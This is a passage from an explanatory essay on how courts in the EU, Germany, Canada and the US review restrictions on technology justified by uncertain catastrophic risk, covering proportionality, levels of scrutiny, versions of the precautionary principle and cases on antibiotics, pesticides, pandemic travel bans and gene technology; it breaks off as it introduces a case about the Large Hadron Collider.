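# How courts weigh speculative catastrophic risk when reviewing rules that restrict technology

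## How courts test a rule that limits rights when the danger is uncertain

Governments sometimes restrict a technology or an activity because it might cause a catastrophe, before anyone can show that it will. The people and companies affected often challenge these restrictions in court, and judges must decide whether an event that may never happen justifies limiting their freedom now. Courts in the European Union, Germany, Canada, the United States, South Africa and New Zealand have faced some form of this problem in cases about pandemic measures, antibiotics, pesticides, gene technology, a particle collider, software and AI. The hardest cases concern catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event that would kill or gravely harm very many people, or do comparable and irreversible damage.

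Judges mostly have no separate doctrine for catastrophes. They use the same tests they apply to any rule that limits a right, and those tests depend heavily on facts.

### How a challenge runs

In a hypothetical case, a parliament worries that someone might use a desktop DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints genetic material to order, to make a virus and start an epidemic, though nobody has. It bans anyone outside a licensed laboratory from owning one, and bans everyone from publishing instructions for building one. A hobby biologist sues over the law because he owns a synthesiser and writes a newsletter on how to build them.

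The claimant must first show that the rule limits one of her rights. This is easy with a ban on publishing, which limits freedom of expression. The state must then justify the limit or lose the case. Some scholars would instead make the claimant prove that the limit is excessive when the facts are uncertain. Friedman and Sangiuliano (2025), in *Proportionality and precaution*, object that this change would make rights worth less and put the cost of litigation on the side with less money.

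In *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, Labelle Eastaugh writes that Canadian courts usually require the state to prove its case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), but may depart from that standard where a question by its nature does not allow that kind of answer. With catastrophes, much depends on what the state has to show to be more likely than not. If it must show that the disaster will happen, no rule against a one-in-a-thousand event could survive. If it must show only that a real risk exists, it can win while conceding that the disaster will probably never come.

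### The four steps of proportionality

European constitutional courts and the two top European courts, in Luxembourg and Strasbourg, mostly decide whether a limit is justified by a test called proportionality. Canada has its own influential version, the Oakes test. The judges go through four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Preventing a man-made epidemic passes at once.
2. **Suitability.** The rule must be able to serve its aim. If building guides have circulated on foreign websites for years, the publishing ban may achieve little.
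3. **Necessity.** There must be no less restrictive alternative, meaning another measure that would serve the aim about as well while limiting the right less. Parliament could have made manufacturers install software that refuses to print known dangerous sequences.
4. **Balancing.** The good that the rule does must outweigh the harm to the biologist's rights and to everyone in her position.

Only the first step of the proportionality test, whether the aim is legitimate, is a purely legal question. In *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, Sánchez Barroso points out that the other steps often rest on facts, and the COVID-19 pandemic showed how each can fail when those facts are missing. Governments limited the number of people indoors while scientists were still arguing over whether the virus travelled through the air, so nobody could be sure that the limits were suitable. Curfews later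 turned out to be counterproductive in some countries. Necessity was also hard to judge, because scientific bodies could offer only scenarios from mild to extreme, and a government that prepared for the wrong one would restrict more than it had to. More than 150 countries closed schools partly or wholly without knowing clearly how much this would benefit health or harm children, which left a court to balance two unknowns. Sánchez Barroso concludes that the test can still identify measures that are clearly pointless or excessive, but that it cannot be the only check.

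### The American levels of scrutiny

American courts first decide how strictly to review a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out the three levels of scrutiny for laws that affect speech. Any of the three can apply to the invented rule, depending on which part of it the biologist challenges.

A ban on owning a machine regulates conduct. If it doesn't burden speech, American courts apply rational-basis review and uphold it if they can think of "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" that would make it sensible. The legislature needs a plausible concern but doesn't have to provide evidence for it.

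But if the biologist films lessons with her machine, the ownership ban burdens her speech as a side effect. Courts have sometimes given such laws intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rationality review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

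The ban on publishing instructions restricts speech based on its content, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive means would serve it. Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling interest, but the ban fails if the screening software would work about as well.

The *Paxton* case shows how much the choice of level matters. It concerned a Texas law that requires certain pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rationality review and lifted the block. The U.S. Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Filters might work as well or better, but intermediate scrutiny did not require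 Texas to choose the least restrictive means. The majority also described strict scrutiny as a test that laws should almost always fail. Justice Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny but thought the law might well pass it, so the level of scrutiny may not fully determine the outcome.

Courts still disagree about which level of scrutiny to apply. On 31 March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, as it applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients. The Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that two lower courts had upheld the ban under minimal scrutiny as a rule about professional conduct. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices voted eight to one to send the case back for strict scrutiny. Judges may therefore reject a legislature's description of its rule as one about conduct.

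### What can be uncertain

In the DNA case the government may be unsure whether anyone will ever make such a virus at home, how many people it would kill, and whether the ban would make the event less likely. Friedman and Sangiuliano count all three (likelihood, severity and efficacy) among the doubts that precaution has to deal with. A simple model shows how they combine:

*lives saved per year = p × L × e*

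Here *p* is the chance of an epidemic in a given year without the rule, *L* is the number of deaths it would cause, and *e* is the fraction of that chance the rule removes. If *p* is one in a million, *L* is ten million and *e* is one half, the rule saves five lives a year on average. If *e* is zero, the rule saves nobody, however large *L* is. A government with excellent evidence of the danger but no evidence that its rule reduces it has therefore made only part of its case. In a proportionality test, suitability depends on *e*, and necessity depends on how *e* for the rule compares with *e* for the alternatives. The size and likelihood of the harm matter mostly at the balancing stage.

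A probability as low as one in a million can still be used in this arithmetic, and Labelle Eastaugh notes that even very unlikely events are worth preventing if the damage would be large enough. An unknown probability poses a different problem. The literature on precaution calls this uncertainty, meaning that people can name the outcomes but the evidence does not let them estimate the probabilities with confidence. A coin toss is not uncertain in this sense, although it is in ordinary speech, because everyone knows the odds.

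If experts' estimates of *p* run from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the same formula gives anything from 50,000 lives a year to one life every 200 years, and nobody can say which end is nearer the truth. A regulator could treat all outcomes as equally likely, but giving the epidemic an even chance every year yields 2.5 million lives a year, which no one would believe. It could also use its best judgment of the odds and revise it as evidence arrives. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it "far from clear" which way of deciding is the most rational. Precautionary principles are one proposal for how to decide in such cases.

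### Stewart's four versions of the precautionary principle

By one count, the precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, the American legal scholar Richard Stewart (2002) sorted the main ones into four types. Labelle Eastaugh uses these types to examine how judges reason. The labels and DNA examples below are illustrative.

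| Version | What it holds | Applied to the DNA machine | Permits or justifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar to acting | Scientific uncertainty does not by itself prevent the state from regulating a possible serious harm | Parliament may act although nobody has yet made a virus at home | Permits a rule |
| Margin of safety | If the state regulates, it must keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm | A cap on the length of DNA the machine prints must sit below any length that experts think dangerous | Shapes a rule, but gives no reason to make one |
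| Best technology | The state should require the best available technology unless the proponent shows that there is no meaningful risk | Every machine must carry the best screening software | Claims to justify a rule |
| Prohibition | The state should forbid the activity unless the proponent shows that there is no meaningful risk | Nobody may own a machine until its makers show it to be safe | Claims to justify a rule |

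The "no bar" version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute, but it gives a government little help in court. It answers the objection that the science is unsettled and leaves the government to prove everything else. A Quebec court took roughly this view in 2019 in a case brought by vape shops. It held that saying one acts out of precaution was not enough, especially when the risks were potential and unknown and the interference with rights was proven. An Ontario court had stated the principle far more strongly in 2010, in a dispute over who may donate blood, calling it "the justification for acting in the face of uncertainty". Labelle Eastaugh finds that most Canadian pandemic judgments mixed the two versions, so the stronger one gained acceptance because the weaker one was easy to accept.

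The prohibition version conflicts with rights review because it makes the biologist prove that her machine is safe, when ordinarily the state must justify its limit. A judge who adopted that principle would have decided most of her case before hearing any evidence. Stewart rejects the strong versions. He argues that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, though regulators should allow for people's aversion to very large harms and for the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form "literally paralyzing" because every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The DNA ban, for example, might slow the work of someone who would have found a vaccine.

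Another problem with the strong versions of the precautionary principle is that their supporters limit them to plausible dangers, so that the state cannot ban things out of just any fear. An official who can tell plausible dangers from implausible ones is already roughly estimating probabilities, but the principle is supposed to be for situations in which officials cannot do so.

### Suits that demand a restriction

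The biologist wants the state to leave her alone, but her neighbour is afraid of what she might print. If parliament has done nothing, he may go to court to force a ban. He may argue that the state has a constitutional duty to protect people's lives and health from dangers posed by others, known as the duty to protect, or he may rely on a statute that requires precaution.

When the biologist challenges a ban, the government has to justify it, so gaps in the evidence count against the government. The neighbour who demands a ban generally has to establish that the state's inaction breaches a duty, so the same gaps count against him. Both could lose on the same science if judges leave the legislature free either to act or to wait. Proportionality is also less suited to the neighbour's case. Sánchez Barroso notes that courts use it especially for "negative rights", which are rights against interference.

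People who demand restrictions have the most use for a strong precautionary principle, since they need one that requires the government to act, not one that merely allows it to. The Canadian legal scholar Chris Tollefson describes a growing body of Canadian case law that arose from attempts to invoke the principle in court. In 2003, in a wilderness group's suit against the minister of heritage, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal described it as a principle against authorising any project that may have serious environmental consequences, even without proof that they will occur. Labelle Eastaugh observes that the court called such a principle paralysing in the same judgment.

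### The dilemma of proof

When the biologist's case comes to trial and the government has no proof, the judges seem to have two choices, and Friedman and Sangiuliano find neither acceptable. The first is to insist on proof, but then no early rule would survive, because a state that does not know how well its measure works can hardly show that a milder one would work less well. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable for many risks, but decisive evidence of an irreversible catastrophe may not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

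Judges can instead relax the demand and defer, accepting the legislature's judgment of the facts in place of their own. But without some limit on deference, the government wins just by saying it is worried.

The U.S. Supreme Court stated both positions in a single dispute, over a law that required cable companies to carry local television stations. In 1994 four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will in fact relieve them, in a passage reproduced in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*. When the dispute returned, *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997) required substantial evidence but told courts to defer to Congress on both the harm and the remedy, to protect its authority to make predictions. The two statements are compatible enough for a television market, where economists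 can study stations that are losing money. They are harder to reconcile for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the harm is conjectural almost by definition and any law against it rests on a prediction.

One problem with partial deference is that judges may defer when they like the result. In one case, Canada's Supreme Court considered it speculative that inaccurate polls just before an election would sway voters. In a later case, it accepted the fear that early results from one side of the country would sway voters on the other. Friedman and Sangiuliano cannot find the difference between the two cases. They quote the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who called deference a perfect tool for judges, "powerful when they want it, meaningless when they don't". They propose that deference rise with the gravity and likelihood of the harm, but a judge would still need to form some view of how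 likely the harm is.

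## European bans on antibiotics and pesticides before harm was proved

EU courts handle the dilemma of proof mostly through procedural requirements. An authority may restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful, but experts must first assess the risk, and the authority must compare what would happen with and without the restriction. The courts developed these requirements largely in disputes over farming, first about antibiotics in animal feed and later about insecticides that may harm bees.

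### The ban on virginiamycin

Farmers used to mix low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster on less food. From the 1970s many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to these drugs and pass the resistance on to people, which would leave doctors fewer ways to treat dangerous infections. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending the practice. But nobody had proved a link between the practice and resistance in people, according to the court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

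Denmark banned one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, on its own territory. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes the evidence behind the ban. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory had warned that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin could also resist other streptogramins, the family of drugs it belongs to, and that this resistance could spread from animals to humans. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins on patients, but doctors might need these drugs later and find that they no longer worked.

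The European Commission asked the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for its opinion on virginiamycin. In July 1998 the committee concluded that the drug posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wrote that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then produced a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

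The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998. It called the ban an interim measure that it might reconsider after further research.

Pfizer, the only company in the world that made virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. It argued that the Council was pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" and had acted out of political expediency. The Court of First Instance (1999) announced that its president would not suspend the ban during the case, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. The ban therefore stayed in force for more than three years before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

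### Hypothetical risks and supported ones

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided on 11 September 2002, the court upheld the ban. It held that an authority does not need conclusive evidence of a risk's existence or severity. Requiring the Council to wait until patients fell ill would defeat the purpose of the precautionary principle. But the court also ruled out bans based on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available when the authority acts must adequately support the existence of the risk, but need not fully demonstrate it.

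The court set this lower limit because nobody can prove that an additive carries no risk, now or in the future. If a hypothetical risk were enough, the Council could ban any additive. German law draws a comparable line and treats danger below it as a residual risk that everyone must bear.

Virginiamycin was above the limit because the Council had evidence for parts of the causal chain. Three studies supported a link between the use of the drug in feed and resistance in humans, and international bodies had published reports on the wider problem. Nobody knew how often resistance passed to humans or how many patients it would harm. In the previous section's formula, the Council had some evidence on *p*, the probability of harm, and *L*, its size, but no reliable figure for either, and the court did not require one.

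It left the choice of how much risk society should accept to the political institutions. They may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. Pfizer argued that the harm would be minor even if resistance did spread, and the court rejected each of its reasons:

- Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully. The court answered that the Council had to consider the whole Community, and that resistance was appearing worldwide and was "virtually irreversible".
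- New antibiotics could replace the old ones. The court thought it reasonable to keep as many different antibiotics working as possible.
- The resistant bacteria made only people with weakened immune systems ill. The court considered the protection of those patients a valid aim in itself.

The ruling suggests that a government could defend the DNA synthesiser ban from the earlier example without waiting for an epidemic. It would presumably need evidence comparable to the rat study, such as an experiment in which a desktop machine printed working parts of a dangerous virus. A thought experiment about what a malicious hobbyist might do would probably count as conjecture.

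However, the court never said how much scientific support is adequate. It also reviewed the Council's conclusions only for "manifest error", meaning an obvious mistake, and refused to choose between competing scientific views. The lower limit therefore rules out bans with no scientific support but does little to separate weak evidence from strong.

### When an authority departs from its scientists

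Pfizer's best argument was that the EU's own expert committee had advised against the ban. The court replied that the committee only gives advice. Its members have scientific legitimacy, but voters cannot hold them accountable, and whether a risk is acceptable is a political decision.

An authority that rejects its experts' opinion must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the reasoning behind that opinion. It must then explain specifically why it disagrees, and its explanation must be at least as scientific as the experts' opinion.

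The Council could depart from the committee's view partly because the two disagreed less than it first appears. The committee had looked for an immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council was concerned with long-term risk across the Community. The court found that the Council had relied mainly on material the committee had analysed. An authority would find it harder to justify departing from its experts' view if they had considered the same long-term danger and dismissed it.

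The court's handling of the rat study is less convincing. It held that the committee's brief dismissal of the study was not a proper scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules. A second committee had discussed the study, but the court refused to treat its discussion as independent advice because the committee consisted of government representatives and did not publish its analysis. The Council therefore had no valid expert opinion on an important piece of evidence. The court accepted this as an exceptional case because it considered the Council well enough informed by the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments.

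Segnana notes similar leniency in *Alpharma v Council*, which the court decided on the same day. Nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc, the banned antibiotic in that case, but the court allowed the Council to reason from what scientists knew about related drugs. The Council applied a consistent criterion, removing antibiotics that doctors also used on people, and left four others on the market. This is an example of tailoring, the fit between a rule and the danger it addresses.

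Segnana thinks the court struck the right balance, because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. The drawback is that a well-advised government can meet most of these conditions by writing a careful explanation.

### Two pesticide judgments on one day

On 17 May 2018 the General Court decided two challenges to EU restrictions on insecticides. The Commission won the case brought by Bayer and Syngenta and lost most of the one brought by BASF.

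Bayer and Syngenta made three neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. Accidents involving misuse killed honeybee colonies in 2008 and 2009. In 2012 scientists published three studies of doses too small to kill bees outright, which Bozzini and Stokes (2018) summarise in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*. Honeybees exposed to one of the substances were worse at finding their way back to the hive, and bumblebee colonies exposed to another produced 85% fewer new queens than untreated colonies. The third study found that exposed bees foraged less.

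The evidence was mixed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses such risks, said the concentrations in the experiments were higher than those normally found in nectar and called for more research. In January 2013, after a broader review, it reported a high acute risk to bees from dust during sowing and from nectar and pollen in some crops. It also listed many gaps in the data, including data on the long-term survival of colonies.

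That May, the Commission banned the use of the three substances on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying leaves after flowering, when bees are less likely to visit. Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta also asked for at least €367.9 million in compensation.

In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union applied the test from *Pfizer* and dismissed both actions. The Commission had an easier case than the Council did in 2002 because its scientific agency had found a risk. The law had also become stricter. Since 2011, it had allowed an insecticide only if bees' exposure was negligible or their colonies suffered no unacceptable effects. The Commission had to show that the three substances no longer met this standard, which was much easier than showing that they were destroying colonies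 across Europe.

The companies complained that EFSA had worked too fast. It had about eight months and finished before new guidance on testing was ready, so it could only conclude that some risks could not be excluded. The court answered that waiting would have delayed the Commission's decision. Bozzini and Stokes object that whoever sets the deadline also decides which evidence arrives in time. They argue that the courts separate the scientific assessment too neatly from the political decision that follows it.

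In guidance from 2000, which the court quoted, the Commission wrote that it could be prudent to assume the worst where data are inadequate. It admitted that combining several such assumptions would exaggerate the real risk, but thought this gave some assurance against underestimating it. A risk model built this way can show a greater danger than any of the people who built it believe exists, so a judge would need to know which inputs are measurements and which are deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

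### What the missing assessment would have contained

BASF's case concerned fipronil, an insecticide from another chemical family. In August 2013 the Commission limited fipronil's use to greenhouses and to the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, that farmers harvest before they flower. The court annulled these limits in *BASF Agro v Commission*. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting and of doing nothing. By skipping this impact assessment, the Commission had breached the precautionary principle, which it had relied on to justify the limits.

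BASF won only part of its case. The ban on selling and using seeds treated with fipronil stayed in force because BASF did not sell such seeds itself and so could not challenge it.

The duty to assess impacts comes from the Commission's 2000 guidance, which calls for comparing the most likely benefits and costs of action and inaction. The comparison should consider non-economic effects and include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. An assessment for fipronil might have covered the illustrative points below.

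| Affected interest | If the Commission restricts fipronil | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bees | How much of the danger to them would end, given the other insecticides in use | How many colonies fipronil might damage, and how certain the estimate is |
| Farmers | Crops lost to pests, and the price of substitutes | Crops lost because fewer bees pollinate them |
| The wider environment | Harm from whatever farmers use instead | Harm from fipronil to other insects |
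| Manufacturers and sellers | Lost sales and stocks that nobody can use | Continued sales |

This comparison partly answers Sunstein's objection that precaution is paralysing. The Commission can still restrict, but it must also consider the risks of restricting. The first row also covers efficacy, since a ban would achieve little if it left bees just as exposed to other poisons.

Bayer had also complained that there was no impact assessment, and the court's answer shows that the duty demands little. It was enough that the Commission had "acquainted itself with the effects" of the restrictions, good and bad. The Commission did not need to write a formal report or produce precise figures, since under uncertainty such figures usually depend on unknown quantities.

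Even so, some of the Commission's evidence was thin. Several member states had already suspended certain uses of neonicotinoids, and none had reported that this damaged harvests or the environment. Bayer pointed out that the Commission had not investigated and so could not expect to find damage. The court still let the Commission treat the lack of reports as a sign that any damage was insignificant. That inference is weak if the states were not monitoring for damage.

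The two judgments are therefore consistent, but the difference between winning and losing was small. The court upheld the limits on neonicotinoids because the Commission had made a brief, imperfect comparison, and struck down the limits on fipronil because it had made none. The Commission has since set itself a higher standard. Bozzini and Stokes report that its 2017 guidelines call for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle. This standard also matters outside farming, because the Commission fills in the details of many EU laws, including the AI Act.

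Once the Commission has made the comparison, companies are unlikely to gain much from it. The General Court held that environmental protection takes precedence over economic interests and can justify even substantial losses for some businesses. BASF's victory also changed little on farms because, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, the company had already decided not to seek renewal of fipronil as a seed treatment.

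### The appeal, and challenges from the other side

Bayer appealed without Syngenta. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). It could review only points of law, so it did not weigh the bee studies again. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions on use* reports that the member states had voted in April 2018 to extend the neonicotinoid ban beyond the disputed rules to all field crops.

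Campaigners also go to court when they think the EU is too permissive. In *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025), a group that campaigns for pollinators sued the Commission in the EU's General Court. BASF, which had fought the Commission over fipronil, intervened on the Commission's side, as did CropLife Europe, the pesticide industry's association.

The duty to assess impacts may also help campaign groups. The Commission has proposed changes to EU pesticide law, including indefinite approval of active substances. *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus*, published by the campaign group foodwatch in January 2026, examines whether the Commission could lawfully make the proposal without an impact assessment. BASF used the lack of an assessment to attack a restriction, and foodwatch is raising the same issue about a proposal to loosen one.

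### Precaution applied to travel bans

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments restricted people's movements on evidence often as incomplete as the evidence about bees. In July 2020 Belgium sorted European countries into green, orange and red zones and banned non-essential travel to and from the red ones. It put Sweden in the red zone on 12 July. Nordic Info, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia, cancelled its trips to Sweden and advised customers already there to come home. Three days later Belgium moved Sweden to orange, which meant it only advised against going.

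Nordic Info sued the Belgian state for its losses, and a Brussels court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed pandemic travel bans. *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls* (Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, 2025) analyses the 2023 judgment, *Nordic Info v Belgian State*. The Court of Justice held that a state may restrict travel for entire populations to fight a pandemic, and may stop people from leaving as well as entering. The rules must be clear, non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to challenge in court. The Court of Justice left the Brussels court to decide whether the Belgian measures were proportionate, but strongly suggested that they were.

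Dąbrowska-Kłosińska criticises the court for extending the precautionary principle from products to people while requiring less scientific evidence than in product cases. In her view, the court set a low burden of proof for proportionality and treated political assumptions about the data as epidemiological evidence.

The effect is greatest at the necessity step. Belgium already required tests and quarantine for people arriving from red zones, so it might have relied on those and let people travel. Nobody could say confidently from the data of July 2020 how much protection the ban added. A judge who holds the state to its burden of proof would count that uncertainty against Belgium, but a judge who extends precaution to doubts about whether milder measures would work could uphold the ban because of it.

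*Pfizer* does not obviously support this extension. The main uncertainty there was whether virginiamycin in feed would harm people. By July 2020 the danger of COVID-19 was plain, and the doubt was about whether travel restrictions were a suitable response. Before the pandemic, EU authorities had mostly regarded such restrictions as a poor way to deal with public health problems. The court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, acknowledged that the scientific evidence, including the World Health Organization's advice, was conflicting and kept changing. He still concluded that the measures passed, though Dąbrowska-Kłosińska notes that he often wrote only that they "seemed" suitable or necessary.

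In the court's defence, Belgium could hardly have run a trial of border closures while the virus was spreading. It also revised Sweden's classification within three days, so it was at least adjusting the ban to new information. Nordic Info, which saw the colour codes as mismanagement, had already cancelled its trips by then. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska expects the judgment to make it harder to hold governments accountable for such decisions, which leaves travellers and businesses to bear the losses.

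## Germany in 2010: the gene technology act and the particle collider

In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which tests laws and official decisions against the country's constitution, ruled on two unproven dangers. In February it turned away a woman who wanted the government to act against a particle collider she feared would destroy the Earth. In November it upheld restrictions on people who grow genetically modified crops. Both decisions let the state's choice stand, and both cite a 1978 judgment about a nuclear reactor.

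### The Kalkar reactor and practical reason

In December 1972 the authorities issued a first building permit at Kalkar, in western Germany, for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the builder had to take every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A higher administrative court thought that parliament owed citizens more specific rules for something as dangerous as plutonium, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

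The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). *Das Gentechnik-Urteil* (Kluth 2012) reprints the court's reasoning about risk. The court reasoned that a legislature estimates future accidents mainly from how often similar ones happened in the past, but must rely on simulations for a new technology, which has no such record. Either way, its knowledge is only approximate, and any new experience can correct it. A legislature that had to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would have to ban almost all technology, so an estimate based on "practical reason" has to be enough. The danger that remains is residual risk.

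The judges read the act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible accident, the lower the probability had to be. They gave no figures, leaving the authorities to decide how much risk was acceptable and to keep adjusting the safety measures as science advanced. The judges thought this vagueness made people safer, because rigid rules would fall behind the technology.

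The judges also refused to predict whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful. No one could know that in advance, and the law contained no standard for deciding it, so the choice belonged to parliament and the government. But where reasonable people can doubt whether a danger exists, every branch of the state must try to recognise it early, and parliament must act again if signs of it appear.

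Kluth concludes that when judges cannot assess the result, they should examine the procedure more closely, especially whether the legislature gathered the available science thoroughly. He also shows how a society can change its mind about residual risk without learning much. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to give up nuclear power by 2022. People had known from the start that such accidents could happen, although the government spoke of a new insight. In Kluth's view only the political assessment was new, though he accepts that the accident justified reexamining the law.

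### What growers of modified crops had to do

Germany tightened its Genetic Engineering Act in 2004. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the changes through a procedure that allows a state to attack a federal law without waiting for an injured citizen to sue. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) deals mainly with these duties:

- **A site register.** Farmers had to report every field of modified crops at least three months before sowing. Anyone could look up online what was growing, where, and on how much land. The farmer's name and address went only to people who could show a justified interest that no stronger interest in privacy outweighed.
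- **Precautions.** Growers had to keep modified material from spreading, for example by leaving distance between fields.
- **Liability without fault.** If pollen drifted next door and the neighbour could no longer sell a harvest, or had to label it as modified, or lost an organic label, the grower could owe compensation even after following good practice. If several growers might have caused the damage, the neighbour did not have to prove which of them did.

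Saxony-Anhalt argued that these rules violated the freedom of research and growers' rights to property, to pursue their occupation and to control their personal data. Regulators approved modified crops only after assessing their safety, so the state argued that approved crops posed no danger that could justify such burdens. It also argued that the register would help vandals find fields to destroy. Growers would be unable to calculate the financial risk and probably unable to insure against it, the state said, and this risk would deter universities from running field trials.

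### How unsettled science helped the legislature

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that scientists had not settled the long-term effects of gene technology, but it counted this in parliament's favour. It explained in a press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), that gene technology intervenes in "the elementary structures of life" with consequences that are very hard or impossible to reverse. Modified organisms may be impossible to contain once they are released. Parliament therefore had a special duty of care. The constitution also requires the state to protect natural resources for future generations, so parliament was pursuing a constitutional aim when it limited the growers' rights.

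The act also covers the accidental offspring of modified plants, and Saxony-Anhalt objected to this breadth. In its most far-reaching step, the court let parliament assume that such organisms carry what lawyers call a "basic risk" simply because of how people make them (Bickenbach, *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*). While the science was unsettled, nobody had to prove empirically that they were dangerous. This basic risk is close to the hypothetical risk that the EU court in *Pfizer* would not accept as grounds for a ban.

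Uncertainty also made the rules easier to defend at the necessity step, because only a milder measure that would evidently work as well could have defeated them. The judges rejected each suggestion:

| Milder alternative | Why the court thought it would not work as well |
|---|---|
| Rely on the safety check before approval | Approval rests on a forecast, which cannot exclude unforeseen harm |
| Publish only the municipality, not the field | Neighbours could not plan their own crops around the modified ones |
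| Pay damages from a fund with public money | Growers would have less reason to prevent damage, and taxpayers would subsidise them |

The seed industry had already refused to set up a voluntary fund of its own.

The court was less convincing on vandalism. It admitted that people could use the online data to plan crimes against farmers, but said that activists had destroyed fields before the register existed, that the police should deal with them, and that there was no sign yet that the register had made the problem bad enough to require more protection. But a register that makes an existing problem worse still adds to the burden on growers, and the court did not estimate by how much.

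### Objections, and the limits of the ruling

Bickenbach objects most strongly to the effect on research. Field trials are one of the main ways to find out whether modified plants are dangerous. If liability makes trials too expensive, scientists will not get the evidence they need to settle the science, and parliament can keep citing that uncertainty to justify the liability. He considers the liability rule prohibitive in practice and complains that the court did not work through the proportionality test properly for research.

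The judges acknowledged that research reduces uncertainty. They described the European "step by step" principle, under which scientists release modified organisms on a larger scale only after the previous, smaller step has proved safe. They also noted that an early trial may be the riskiest, because nobody yet knows how the organism behaves, and that liability would give researchers a reason to choose their sites carefully. The court found parliament's belief that it could promote research and protect the public at the same time "defensible", which is roughly the standard it later applied in its tenability review of a pandemic curfew.

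It is hard to say how much the liability rule held back German research. Bickenbach notes that commercial growing mattered little in Germany and that the national farmers' association advised its members against it, so the law was not the only thing deterring growers.

Kluth, whose study the plant biotechnology association InnoPlanta commissioned, thinks the court never gave sufficient grounds for the basic risk. He also accuses it of confusing the aim of guarding against unknown harm to health and nature with the aim of coexistence, which means keeping conventional, organic and modified farming possible side by side. Only the first aim depends on modified crops being dangerous, since an organic farmer whose maize picks up modified genes may lose money even if the maize is safe to eat.

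This criticism also limits how far a government could rely on the judgment. Part of the case for the register and most of the case for liability rested on ordinary economic damage between neighbours, and German law already held landowners liable for some nuisances without fault. A government that could cite only the basic risk would have a weaker case.

The rules were also fairly mild, since nobody lost the right to grow an approved crop. Growers could skip precautions that existed only for a neighbour's economic benefit if the neighbour agreed in writing or did not answer an enquiry within a month. The court said that the authorities could demand only what was necessary and reasonable in each case, and could not require absolute safety if that would amount to banning approved crops. It might have wanted better evidence for an outright ban, though it said that the aims behind the precautions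 were important enough to justify even limits on who may enter an occupation.

### The woman who feared a black hole

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring-shaped machine, 27 kilometres around, in which physicists smash protons together at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, runs it under the border between Switzerland and France. Physicists were discussing a theory of gravity under which the collisions might create miniature black holes, and a black hole can in principle grow by pulling in the matter around it.

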